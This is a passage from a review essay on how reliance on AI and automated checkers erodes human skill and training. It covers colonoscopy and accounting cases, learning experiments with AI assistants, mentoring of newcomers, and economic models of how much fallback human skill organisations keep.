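Critics have pointed out that the Polish study's other measures did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, proportionally about as much as the main result, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, barely changed (0.062 and 0.063). If the doctors did get worse, they seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

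When a doctor misses a growth, the hospital needs to know whether the cause was lack of skill or lack of effort, because a doctor who is hurrying needs more time or a reminder, not retraining. To find out, a hospital could show doctors recorded examinations with known growths, before the AI arrives and again a few months later, and require them to take the full time over each one. Doctors who found just as many growths the second time would still have the skill.

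The answer also affects how much credit AI deserves for finding more adenomas. Across 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether some of this gap arose because earlier use of AI had weakened the skills of the doctors working without it. Zhou finds this hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

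### Accountants who lost a whole task

In colonoscopy the doctor still looks at every part of the bowel, but a company studied by the information-systems researcher Rinta-Kahila had handed nearly a whole task to software. For more than a decade, its accountants had used the software to track the value of clients' buildings and equipment as they aged and to produce the reports needed for tax and other purposes. The software followed fixed rules and did not use AI. In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, Rinta-Kahila describes how, when the company stopped using the software, the accountants found they could no longer do the work.

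The company learned of the problem only when a client found errors in reports the accountants had prepared by hand. It had to pay the software's maker to correct the reports, and the accountants had to relearn the task.

The loss had gone unnoticed because the software worked almost perfectly. As long as it ran, the reports were right, and nobody had a reason to ask whether the accountants could have produced them without it. According to Rinta-Kahila, the accountants had lost track of what the software was doing and stopped checking its reports. They had also stopped keeping up with tax law, since the software's maker did that for them. Practice on old cases would not have been enough, because even an accountant who perfectly remembered the rules from ten years earlier would have filled in some of the reports wrongly.

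One company's experience can't show how common this is, and Rinta-Kahila heard about it only after things had gone wrong. The accounting manager still thought the software was highly beneficial and believed the team had just been caught off guard. That may be fair, since the software saved the company years of tedious work and its accountants relearned the task. The harm would have been much harder to justify if a mistake in the first few reports could have killed someone.

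### What slows the loss

Tatel found that accuracy faded more slowly when people had some chance to perform a task during the gap, even if only in an earlier test. Practising a skill well past the point of first getting it right, which psychologists call *overlearning*, also protects it. Earlier reviewers rated overlearning as perhaps the most important protection, but Arthur and colleagues had too few studies that measured it to confirm this.

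Casner and colleagues conclude from the 1971 experiment that a well-learned physical skill needs only occasional practice, while mental skills need frequent practice however well people learned them at first. They suggest that pilots might also maintain their navigation skills by actively following what the computer does, but doubt that people can keep this up when the computer rarely fails.

According to Ruhr University Bochum (2022), a review by Klostermann and colleagues found that even watching a video can bring a skill back to mind, although people with less experience gain more from hands-on exercises. Relearning is often quick. Tatel notes that people do badly on their first attempt after a long gap and then improve rapidly. An engineer with a free afternoon before taking over from a failed checker might regain much of the old skill by reviewing a few dozen past changes, but an aircraft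 crew that has just lost its airspeed readings has no time to practise before responding.

### Did earlier technologies do the same?

Few people now believe that literacy made anyone less intelligent, though Plato objected to writing because he thought it would weaken the mind. People have long had the same worry about other new tools, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects more recent evidence against it. Two meta-analyses of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Another, covering 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, found that those who used everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This may be because people in better mental health use more technology, but the result doesn't suggest that technology does general harm.

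These findings are a good reason to doubt that AI will make people generally less capable, but they have less bearing on particular skills. The accountants could have been in excellent mental health and still unable to prepare a depreciation report. Some tools do seem to weaken the skill they replace. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which people who habitually used satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory, which also declined more steeply over three years. Few drivers mind, because the navigation system nearly always works and a wrong turn does little harm.

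Generative AI might do more harm than earlier tools because it can take over reasoning as well as storage and arithmetic. Margondai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with only early and limited support. Sánchez is similarly cautious about the Polish colonoscopy finding, classing it as a "signal", a result from a single study or a weak design that needs further testing. But Sánchez also warns that the shortage of strong evidence doesn't show that AI is safe, since researchers usually design trials to detect benefits and seldom to detect harm.

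The case for deskilling is strongest where people stop doing a task altogether. Memory experiments, the pilots' navigation errors and the accountants' reports all support it, and nothing about AI makes an unused skill less likely to fade. The case is much weaker where people keep doing the work with AI's help, because the best evidence is one study whose reported fall is disputed and one longer study that found no fall. AI agents that complete whole tasks are moving more jobs towards the accountants' situation. An engineer who reads only the changes the AI flags gets far less practice at finding faults than one who reads every change, but nobody has yet measured how much skill the first engineer loses. Margondai and colleagues note that the evidence in software so far consists of industry data and developers' self-reports.

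## How newcomers learn, or fail to learn, when AI does the entry-level work

The newest engineer on the software team has yet to learn how to check code, unlike colleagues whose skills have faded. Engineers used to learn much of this on jobs that an AI system now finishes in minutes.

New engineers used to start with small jobs, such as updating a library or renaming a field, where a mistake did little harm. After a dozen updates, they knew what a normal one looked like. When an update broke something, they had to find out why, and a senior colleague who read the change pointed out anything they had missed. As they needed fewer corrections, the team gave them harder work. An AI system can now produce the same updates for less money, but doing this work also trained engineers to become reviewers.

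Newcomers pick up some *tacit knowledge* this way, meaning practical skill that people can't fully put into words. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who thought that apprentices following a master's example learn rules that even the master doesn't consciously know. Ide also cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of office closures and reopenings at a large American company, in which younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

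AI changes whom newcomers ask for help. In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, a 2026 interview study of junior developers, 12 of 13 accounts describe juniors no longer asking senior colleagues about syntax, libraries and implementation because AI answered those questions. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and system design. Most thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. Senior engineers may be glad to spend their time on more interesting questions, but when basic questions go to an AI, they lose a way to see what the newcomer has misunderstood.

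### Good work from people who have learned little

Psychologists distinguish *performance*, how well someone does during practice, from *learning*, the change that remains after a delay and in new conditions. Fan (2026) explains in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that one can improve without the other. AI can make practice go very smoothly, but people often learn more from practice that feels difficult.

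*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that measured both in nearly 1,000 high-school pupils. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes the set-up, at a school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher gave a lesson, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. During practice, one group used textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers.

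| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with pupils without AI | Exam score, compared with pupils without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A teacher who saw only the practice sheets would have thought both tools worked very well. The pupils also misjudged their progress. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better.

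The guided tutor, GPT Tutor, prevented the harm, but its users learned no more than pupils with a textbook. It is also unclear which of its features protected them, because it was both less likely than GPT Base to give answers away and more accurate. The researchers had supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solutions, whereas GPT Base gave the correct answer only 51% of the time, and many pupils copied its mistakes.

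A much larger data set shows the same split between assisted and unassisted results. Fan describes research by Rismanchian and colleagues on 3.2 million interactions with an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems AI could easily do for them. Their scores rose on unsupervised work and fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. According to FutureEd, Rismanchian worries that the same thing may be happening in writing and science.

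Mentors read a new programmer's code partly to find out what the newcomer understands, which can be harder when AI may have written it. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines mentoring in Google Summer of Code, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors on open-source software projects. One mentor chose an applicant whose "proposal looked correct", then discovered that the applicant couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and received an AI-generated answer. The study is based on interviews with 15 mentors and administrators but no newcomers, so it can't show how much the newcomers had learned.

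### Learning a programming library with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured what programmers learn when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. They recruited 52 software engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. They all then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

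According to Anthropic, where the research took place, the engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either difference is large enough that an engineer in the middle of the AI group would have ranked in about the bottom quarter of the other group.

The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But all of them completed the second task in time, while four of the 26 without AI did not.

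The gap was largest on questions about diagnosing errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors. The median engineer in that group encountered three, compared with one in the AI group. Some were mistyped names, but others came from misusing Trio, and fixing those required understanding how the library worked. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. It is still worrying for a team that expects newcomers to review AI-written code, because finding out why code fails is a large part of that job.

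Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How the engineers used AI | Number of engineers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
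| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 engineers in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference. The groups are tiny, and because the engineers chose how to work, those who asked about concepts may already have been keener or quicker to learn.

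Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience. They were new to Trio, and at every level of experience those with AI scored lower on average than those without it. Never-skilling can therefore also affect experienced programmers when they take up an unfamiliar tool, as software engineers often do.

The engineers took the quiz straight after the tasks and had no need to use Trio again. The experiment also had no group with human help, so it can't show whether getting the answer from a colleague does as much harm. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with AI agents, which require even less from the user than a chat assistant does.

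### Giving up sooner

Tracing a fault can take hours, so a newcomer also has to be willing to keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested in three online experiments whether brief use of AI makes people give up sooner. Some participants worked through a series of problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers removed without warning. Others never had AI. Participants could skip any problem without penalty. The table compares the two groups on the last three problems, which everyone did alone.

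| Experiment | Participants analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with AI could pass that test by copying. They excluded 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

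The assistant in these experiments had the correct solution to every fraction problem, so wrong answers can't explain the drop, though they might explain part of the harm from GPT Base.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had AI. Those who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89%. Ignoring the assistant should not have made them do better than people who never had one, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start. The test beforehand found no such difference, but it had only three easy problems.

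These participants received the same pay whether or not they solved the problems. A newcomer whose job depends on finding a fault has more reason to keep trying. The experiments took about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so they can't show whether the effect lasts. Fan cites a trial by Barcaui in which 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

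### Workers who kept what they learned

AI help can also leave people more capable. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the assistant went down, agents who had used it kept some of that improvement.

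Tsipursky suggests that agents learned because they could revise a suggested reply, see how the customer reacted and try again with the next customer. The kind of work may also matter. A good reply to a billing question will help the next customer who asks the same thing, so the AI's suggestion is worth memorising. But the repair for one software fault seldom fixes the next, so an engineer who remembers it has not necessarily learned how to find faults.

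Two trials that Fan reviews also found gains. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant and later tested everyone without it. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of that advantage remained a week later. In Kumar and colleagues' trial, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI system assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. The learners did the work and the AI commented on it, much as a senior colleague does when reading a newcomer's code.

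*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment in which Autor and colleagues gave AI to practising patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, the juniors who had been given AI did no better on average than juniors in the comparison group, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others.

### Does it depend on who does the thinking?

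Most of these results would fit the simple explanation that people learn when they do the thinking themselves and don't when the AI does it for them. Fan tests this explanation against the evidence by separating what a tool offers from what its user does with it. For example, a pupil can click through hints without reading them, and an engineer can ask for a finished answer to check their own.

Three of the trials that Fan reviews randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI help, and they show that a tool's design affects learning. None of them randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did. In the studies that compared people who asked for explanations with people who asked for answers, participants chose which to ask for. Fan therefore calls the amount of thinking people do a "strong, consistent, but not yet established candidate" for explaining the differences in learning.

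More effort for the learner isn't always better. In a trial by Alsaiari and colleagues with 329 students, those who received only prompts to reflect on their work often did nothing with them, while those who received direct advice had about three times the odds of revising. Beginners may need someone to tell them what is wrong before they can benefit from reflecting on it.

Yao's own study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025 to look for the same pattern in ordinary practice. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so the study relies on signs of it in users' practice records: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries after an error.

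Most of these users had no link to the study's two elite contests, which ban AI. In this group, users who showed these signs more strongly improved less after ChatGPT's release. Their ratings rose about 18 points less, or 6% of the average gain, for each standard deviation increase in the signs. Users who had reached the elite contests showed no significant pattern of this kind. Among those who took up competitive programming after AI coding tools appeared and reached the university contest, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with higher team scores, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds keep out people who let AI replace their practice and admit those who use it to practise better.

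This interpretation supports the simple explanation, but the evidence is indirect. Someone who thinks carefully before submitting would leave the same traces as someone who uses AI. The shift in practice habits also doesn't closely match the timing of any AI tool's release. Codeforces contests are unsupervised, so some ratings may reflect help from AI.

### Learning from the best people

Newcomers also depend on having someone good to learn from. Ide models what happens to them when machines take over entry-level tasks. Everyone in the model works for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Experts combine their skill with routine work done by novices or machines. A novice who works beside an expert acquires that expert's skill. Each working expert trains more than one novice, so the best experts' skills spread and output grows. The least skilled experts can't afford to hire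 anyone, and their skills die out.

A novice would pay to work beside a top expert, but has no savings and can't borrow. Outsiders can't verify what the expert has taught, and a bank can't repossess a skill if the borrower defaults. Because wages can't fall below zero, novices can compensate the expert only with their work. Ide sees something similar in the very long hours of junior investment bankers. Automation reduces the value of that work. An expert who replaces a novice with a machine gains output immediately and has no reason to consider the future income the novice loses.

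In the long run, output in the model grows by a factor of *n*^θ each period, where *n* is the number of novices per expert and θ is higher when exceptional experts are more common. In one of Ide's illustrations, θ is 0.5 and automation reduces *n* from 1.7 to 1.2, so growth falls from about 30% per period (1.7^0.5 = 1.30) to about 10% (1.2^0.5 = 1.10). With Ide's other values, which make machines twice as productive as novices, total output changes as follows.

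| Periods after automation | Output, compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | About the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

If a period lasts ten years, as Ide's discount rate suggests, the economy stays ahead for about three decades and then falls behind. Ide chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to make a forecast. Every novice in this example still has a job and learns from an expert. Growth slows because the best experts take fewer novices, so more novices learn from weaker experts and become weaker mentors themselves. If machines took over so much work that experts needed fewer novices than were available, some novices would get no training.

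Automation can also speed up growth in the model. Suppose a top expert runs one project with four novices. If AI cuts the number of novices needed per project to three but saves the expert enough supervision time to run two projects, the expert trains six people instead of four. Technology that creates new work for novices has a similar effect. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI points the other way, citing a study in which companies that adopted it cut junior employment by 9% relative to other companies, with no change for senior staff. But a Danish study found little effect on earnings, and nobody has yet tracked whether displaced juniors end up with worse mentors.

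Another assumption in the model is that only people can pass on tacit knowledge. If AI systems can learn it from examples, an AI mentor that had learned from the best engineers could teach any number of novices at once, and a shortage of human mentors would matter much less. In the customer support study, less experienced agents began to communicate more like the strongest ones, which suggests this may be possible.

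### Where future reviewers come from

A team that stops training newcomers may not notice the effect for years. Suppose the software team has ten people who can review code unaided. Each year one of the older ones leaves, and an engineer who has spent five years learning the work takes their place. If nobody hired from now on learns it, the team will still have ten capable reviewers for the next five years, because people hired earlier will replace those who leave. After that it will lose one capable reviewer a year, and ten years from now half of its reviewers will lack the skill. It could hire experienced people, but only if other companies have kept training them.

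By then the team will also have fewer people who can teach. Google Summer of Code depends on some newcomers returning as mentors, and Xing and colleagues found that its current mentors are spending more of their time checking whether people understand the code they submit. One organisation left the programme because it could no longer handle the work.

Some projects have tried to ban AI-written code, but mentors found it nearly impossible to tell which code was AI-written. Other projects instead require contributors to understand their code, which mentors can check by asking them to explain it. This also takes mentors' time, but the newcomer may learn from it.

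## Why organisations may keep too little human skill

Keeping reviewers in practice costs an organisation money now, through slower work and training. The organisation benefits only if the reviewers one day have to work without AI. The company whose accountants forgot how to prepare reports seems never to have considered this trade-off. But Gan and Gan show with a mathematical model that an organisation could consider it carefully and still let its reviewers lose most of their skill.

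In their model, as in the software team, reviewers work alongside an *automated checker* that sometimes fails. The *skill reserve* is the organisation's unaided ability when the checker fails.

### What the organisation has to decide

In each period, the organisation chooses how much routine work to leave to its staff as practice and how much separate training to buy. The best choice depends on how skilled the staff already are, how good the checker is, how quickly skills fade, how long training takes to work, and how often and for how long the checker fails.

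In the main illustration, staff lose 15% of their skill each period unless practice or training replaces it, and new training starts to help in the next period. A working checker has a 3% chance of being unavailable in the next period. Once unavailable, it has an 88% chance of remaining so in the next period. Over time, it is unavailable for a fifth of all periods, and each outage lasts about eight periods on average.

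The organisation picks the plan with the lowest total cost, counting practice, training and the expected harm from errors that get through. It bears all of that harm itself and knows all the probabilities, so if it ends up with little skill, the reason cannot be carelessness or indifference to other people.

### Why a better checker makes skill less valuable

Reviewers in the model are useful even while the checker works, because they notice some errors that it misses. Gan and Gan combine what people and the checker contribute using d′, the measure of sensitivity. When sources of evidence are independent, their squared values add up:

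d′² = untrained ability + trained skill + checker

Untrained ability contributes 0.25, and the three checkers being compared contribute 2.25, 6.25 and 16. The false-alarm rate stays at 5%. The table applies this formula to staff who have two units of trained skill and shows what a third unit would add.

| Checker | Errors caught with two units of skill | Errors caught with three units | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
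| None, during an interruption | 44% | 56% | 12 points |
| Least informative | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 points |
| Intermediate | 89.8% | 92.5% | 2.7 points |
| Most informative | 99.57% | 99.70% | 0.13 points |

The third unit of skill catches only about one more error in every 1,000 while the best checker works, but it would catch about 120 more during an interruption. The organisation has to maintain that skill all the time, even though it benefits very little from it in four periods out of five.

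### What happens when the checker fails

Gan and Gan simulate three organisations that differ only in their checkers. Each has had a working checker for a long time before an interruption begins. The figures come from a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration, and nobody has measured such rates in real organisations.

| Checker | Routine work kept as practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | After 1 period | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
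|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Moving from the worst checker to the best raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. But when the checker first fails, detection is only 21.5% with the best checker, compared with 75.0% with the worst. That is not far above the 12.6% that people without special training would manage. The organisation starts rebuilding its skill at once, and after ten periods the gap has narrowed to about 6 points. Recovery is fairly quick here because training in this illustration helps after only one period. It would take longer in a job that takes years to learn.

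The organisation with the best checker cuts practice before it cuts training, because the first hours of training cost less than doing routine work by hand. It ends up with a little training and no practice. A real company in this position could point to its training programme even though none of its staff still checked routine work unaided.

This organisation has chosen well by its own standard, because over the long run, counting periods when the checker works and periods when it is interrupted, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the worst checker. It misses more during interruptions, 41.3% compared with 23.0%, but these take up only a fifth of the time. The overall figures hold only if errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. If a major software update both disabled the checker and introduced new faults, an organisation that had planned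 on equal rates would have kept too little skill even by its own standard.

### When the result fails

A better checking tool reduces the value of human skill only when it can substitute for that skill. Some tools instead make experts more useful, for example by producing evidence that only an expert can interpret. Improving such a tool could give an organisation a reason to keep more skill.

Mathematically, there is also an exception when the organisation tolerates very few false alarms, below about 2.3%. People and the checker together may then catch fewer than half the errors, in which case extra evidence from one can make evidence from the other more valuable. The usual result holds again once the checker and untrained people can together catch at least half the errors, so the exception applies mainly to weak checkers and should matter less as AI improves.

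The model also leaves out how people behave when they have a working checker, including automation bias. An organisation that found cheap, effective training might lose no skill when it adopted a better tool. Gan and Gan suggest introducing a checker to different teams in random order and repeatedly testing their unaided performance, but nobody has done this yet. Studies such as the one of Polish colonoscopy show that unaided detection can get worse, but they don't show that employers chose to maintain less of that skill.

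### How large a reserve to hold

A manager might plan to retrain staff if the checker ever fails for long. Such training can't improve decisions that staff make before it takes effect, and their existing skill may go on fading in the meantime. If no other training is already under way, the organisation needs a starting stock of

required skill ÷ (share of skill that survives each period)^(*L* − 1)

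where *L* is the number of periods before new training helps. Suppose that staff need a skill level of 1, lose 10% of their skill each period and have to wait four periods for the training to help. They need to start with 1/0.9³, or 1.372. The power is three because their skill fades three times between the first decision and the fourth.

| Decision | Skill, starting from 1 | Skill, starting from 1.372 |
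|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| Second | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Third | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Fourth | 0.729 | 1.000 |

Staff who start with exactly the required skill meet the standard once and then fall short three times. If training had begun earlier and were already adding 0.1 each period, a starting level of 1 would be enough. Checking work by hand during the interruption might also maintain skill and so reduce the reserve staff need.

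If a software team's checker goes down for an afternoon, fading hardly matters, and the team only needs enough skill on the day. The extra reserve matters when the checker is gone for a long time, perhaps because its maker has withdrawn it or the team's software has changed too much for it to analyse. If reviewers take five years to train and the team loses 10% of its skill each year, the formula gives 1/0.9⁴, or about 1.52, so the team would need to start with about one and a half times the minimum skill.

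### The lowest cost or a guaranteed minimum

So far the organisation has minimised its expected cost, which gives little weight to unlikely harm. It could instead guarantee a minimum level of skill, such as enough to catch at least 50% of errors if the checker fails. Gan and Gan calculate what this guarantee would cost three organisations that start with the same skill.

| Checker | Lowest expected cost per period | Extra cost of the guarantee |
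|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 1.835 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 1.203 | 0 |
| Most informative | 0.701 | 0.106 |

The guarantee adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because those organisations would keep enough skill anyway. With the best checker, it raises the total cost by about 15%, to 0.807, which is still a third less than with the intermediate checker. An organisation that buys the best checker could therefore pay for the guarantee with a small part of its savings, at least with these parameters.

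With a guaranteed minimum, nobody has to estimate how likely a rare failure is. The minimum also offers some protection against attackers who wait until reviewers are most likely to miss a harmful change. The organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors on average, but 78.5% at the start of an interruption after a long quiet spell, which is when an attacker would act. The protection is limited because an attacker could try many times or use a kind of error that the guarantee doesn't cover.

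Reviewers can also catch more errors during an interruption, without more skill, by accepting more false alarms. If the organisation with the best checker raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%, the share of errors it catches when the checker first fails rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. Suppose the software team has this level of skill and goes a month without its checker, reviewing 190 sound changes and ten faulty ones. With the higher false-alarm rate, it would catch about five faults instead of about two, but hold up 38 sound changes instead of about ten.

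For a short interruption, delaying 28 more sound changes may be less of a burden than years of practice. The team could also stop all releases, and then it would hardly need a reserve. A hospital that has to treat patients that day has much less freedom to stop work.

### When AI fails less often

AI can improve by producing better work or by breaking down less often. Gan and Gan vary the quality of the checker and hold the pattern of interruptions fixed. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) separately vary an AI system's *capability*, which is the quality of its work when it functions, and its *reliability*, which is the probability that it functions.

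Their model covers two periods and focuses on workers who do the job less well than a functioning AI. The employer decides how much of the work to give such a worker. Giving the worker more lowers output now but builds skill the employer will need if the AI fails later. In the second period the employer has no future to prepare for, so if it faces no competition for staff, it leaves all the work to the AI.

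In the model by Singh and colleagues, when there is only one employer, a more reliable AI reduces practice because the employer needs a human backup less often, which makes the backup less valuable. A more capable AI in the second period doesn't change the amount of practice, because the worker's skill then matters only when the AI isn't working. Gan and Gan get a different result because their reviewers also catch errors while the checker is working. Their model suits an engineer who reads every change alongside a checker, while the model by Singh and colleagues better describes someone who takes over only when the AI is down.

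Reliable AI also makes skill harder to maintain. In their model, a worker's skill stays level when the share of work that involves the worker equals

γ ÷ (φ × probability of failure + γ)

where γ is the rate at which skill erodes and φ is the rate at which people learn. With the values they use in their charts, γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, the share is 57% when the AI fails 45% of the time. It rises to 86% when the AI fails 10% of the time and to 98% when it fails 1% of the time. The employer's reason to pay for practice weakens just as the worker needs more of it.

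These percentages depend on the assumption that people learn partly by handling the AI's failures, and so learn less when it fails less often. Realistic simulations of failures could replace some of that lost practice, which would reduce the share of ordinary work that people need to do.

### When checking is the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, consider the whole economy. They argue that once AI makes work very cheap to produce, what limits useful output is people's capacity to verify it. Firms automate a task when AI costs less than a worker's wage, but they can safely rely on the result only if they can also afford to check it. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is

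expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

Verifying work can take milliseconds, as when a compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) finds some errors, or years, as when an investor waits to learn whether a company was a good investment. Experience lowers the cost of verification because an expert can often foresee the outcome instead of waiting for it. If one expert has twice the experience of another and earns 50% more, verification by the more experienced expert costs a quarter less. If experts become so scarce that the more experienced one earns three times as much as the other, it costs 50% more. Verification can therefore become unaffordable even though experts can still do it, and firms may then release the work unchecked.

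In the simplest version of the model, people gain experience from routine work and simulated practice, and lose a fixed share of it each period. Their experience settles at the share of their time they spend on both activities, divided by the rate of loss. If people spend 40% of their time on routine work and lose 10% of their experience per period, their experience settles at 0.4/0.1, or 4. If AI takes over most of the routine work and they spend only 10% of their time on it, their experience falls to 1. Spending another 30% of their time on simulated practice would keep it at 4. This version treats an hour of simulation as equal to an hour of real work, but simulation may build less experience than real work, or more if the simulation is very good.

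Catalini and colleagues also describe a "codifier's curse". When an expert corrects an AI system's work, the correction can become training data that helps the next system work without the expert. An organisation that has its experts correct AI systems may therefore need them less over time.

Part of the scarcity in this theory comes from how it defines human verification. If software can do a check, such as running a standard test on a piece of code, Catalini and colleagues count it as production and no longer as human verification. The remaining checks are therefore limited by people's time, but the theory does not establish how much checking will remain. Catalini and colleagues also do not estimate from data how fast experience would fall. Their argument is more useful for explaining why firms might release work that nobody has properly checked than for predicting how many experts the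 economy will need.

### Sensible saving and underinvestment

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four software companies could each keep their reviewers in practice for $100,000 a year, and all four decide not to.

| Company | Harm that practice would prevent each year | Benefit the company counts | Reason for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60,000 | $60,000 | It can quickly undo a bad release |
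| B | $250,000 | $75,000 | Its customers bear 70% of the harm |
| C | $250,000 | $75,000 | It expects other employers to get 70% of the benefit when its reviewers leave |
| D | $250,000 | $0 | It assumes that its reviewers are still in practice anyway |

Company A is right to stop practice and save the money. The other three companies also stop it, even though its total benefit to everyone would exceed its cost. An outsider who knew only that a company's reviewers were out of practice couldn't tell whether the company was right to stop.

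Economists have also found sensible reasons for cuts like Company A's. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) presents a model in which a firm does best by hiring workers with less knowledge as its AI improves, because experts spend less time correcting the AI's mistakes. Over a middle range of AI capability, though, the firm needs more experts as the AI improves, because less knowledgeable workers rely on it more often and experts have more output to check. A firm can therefore have good reason to save on junior staff while becoming more dependent on senior staff, who still need somewhere to learn the job.

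### When other people bear the harm

Gan and Gan calculate that a company like B with the intermediate checker keeps 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46 if it bears only 30% of the harm from its errors. The company catches 23% of errors, instead of 50%, when the checker first fails. If it bore less than 3.4% of the harm, it would never pay for any skill.

Making the company liable for more of the harm would move it towards the higher figures. Catalini and colleagues likewise expect spending on verification to collapse towards the minimum when nobody has to pay for unchecked failures. But liability wouldn't guarantee any particular level of skill. The organisation that catches 21.5% of errors when its best checker fails already bears all the harm, so a regulator who thinks that is too low would have to require a higher rate.

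Liability also has little effect beyond what a company can pay. Insurance can cover losses above that amount, but it may weaken the incentive to stay skilled. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, considers firms that promise to compensate clients when an AI error gets through. A firm with skilled reviewers will have to pay less often, so the promise costs it less. Clients can therefore treat a promise of large compensation as a sign that the firm has kept its skill, which they couldn't tell from the finished work.

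If an insurer takes on most of the promise without examining the reviewers, an unskilled firm may be able to make the same promise for a similar premium. In Bauer's model, the range of contracts for which the promise separates skilled firms from unskilled ones depends on

firm's own capital + (1 + insurer's mark-up) × quality of the audit × insurer's capital

The quality of an audit is the probability that it reveals the firm's true level of skill. Suppose a firm puts $1 million of its own behind the promise and an insurer adds $10 million, with no mark-up for simplicity. If the insurer never audits, the effective total is $1 million, as if it had added nothing. If its audits reveal the firm's true skill half the time, the effective total is $6 million. A larger policy therefore can't replace an insurer that checks training records and exercises.

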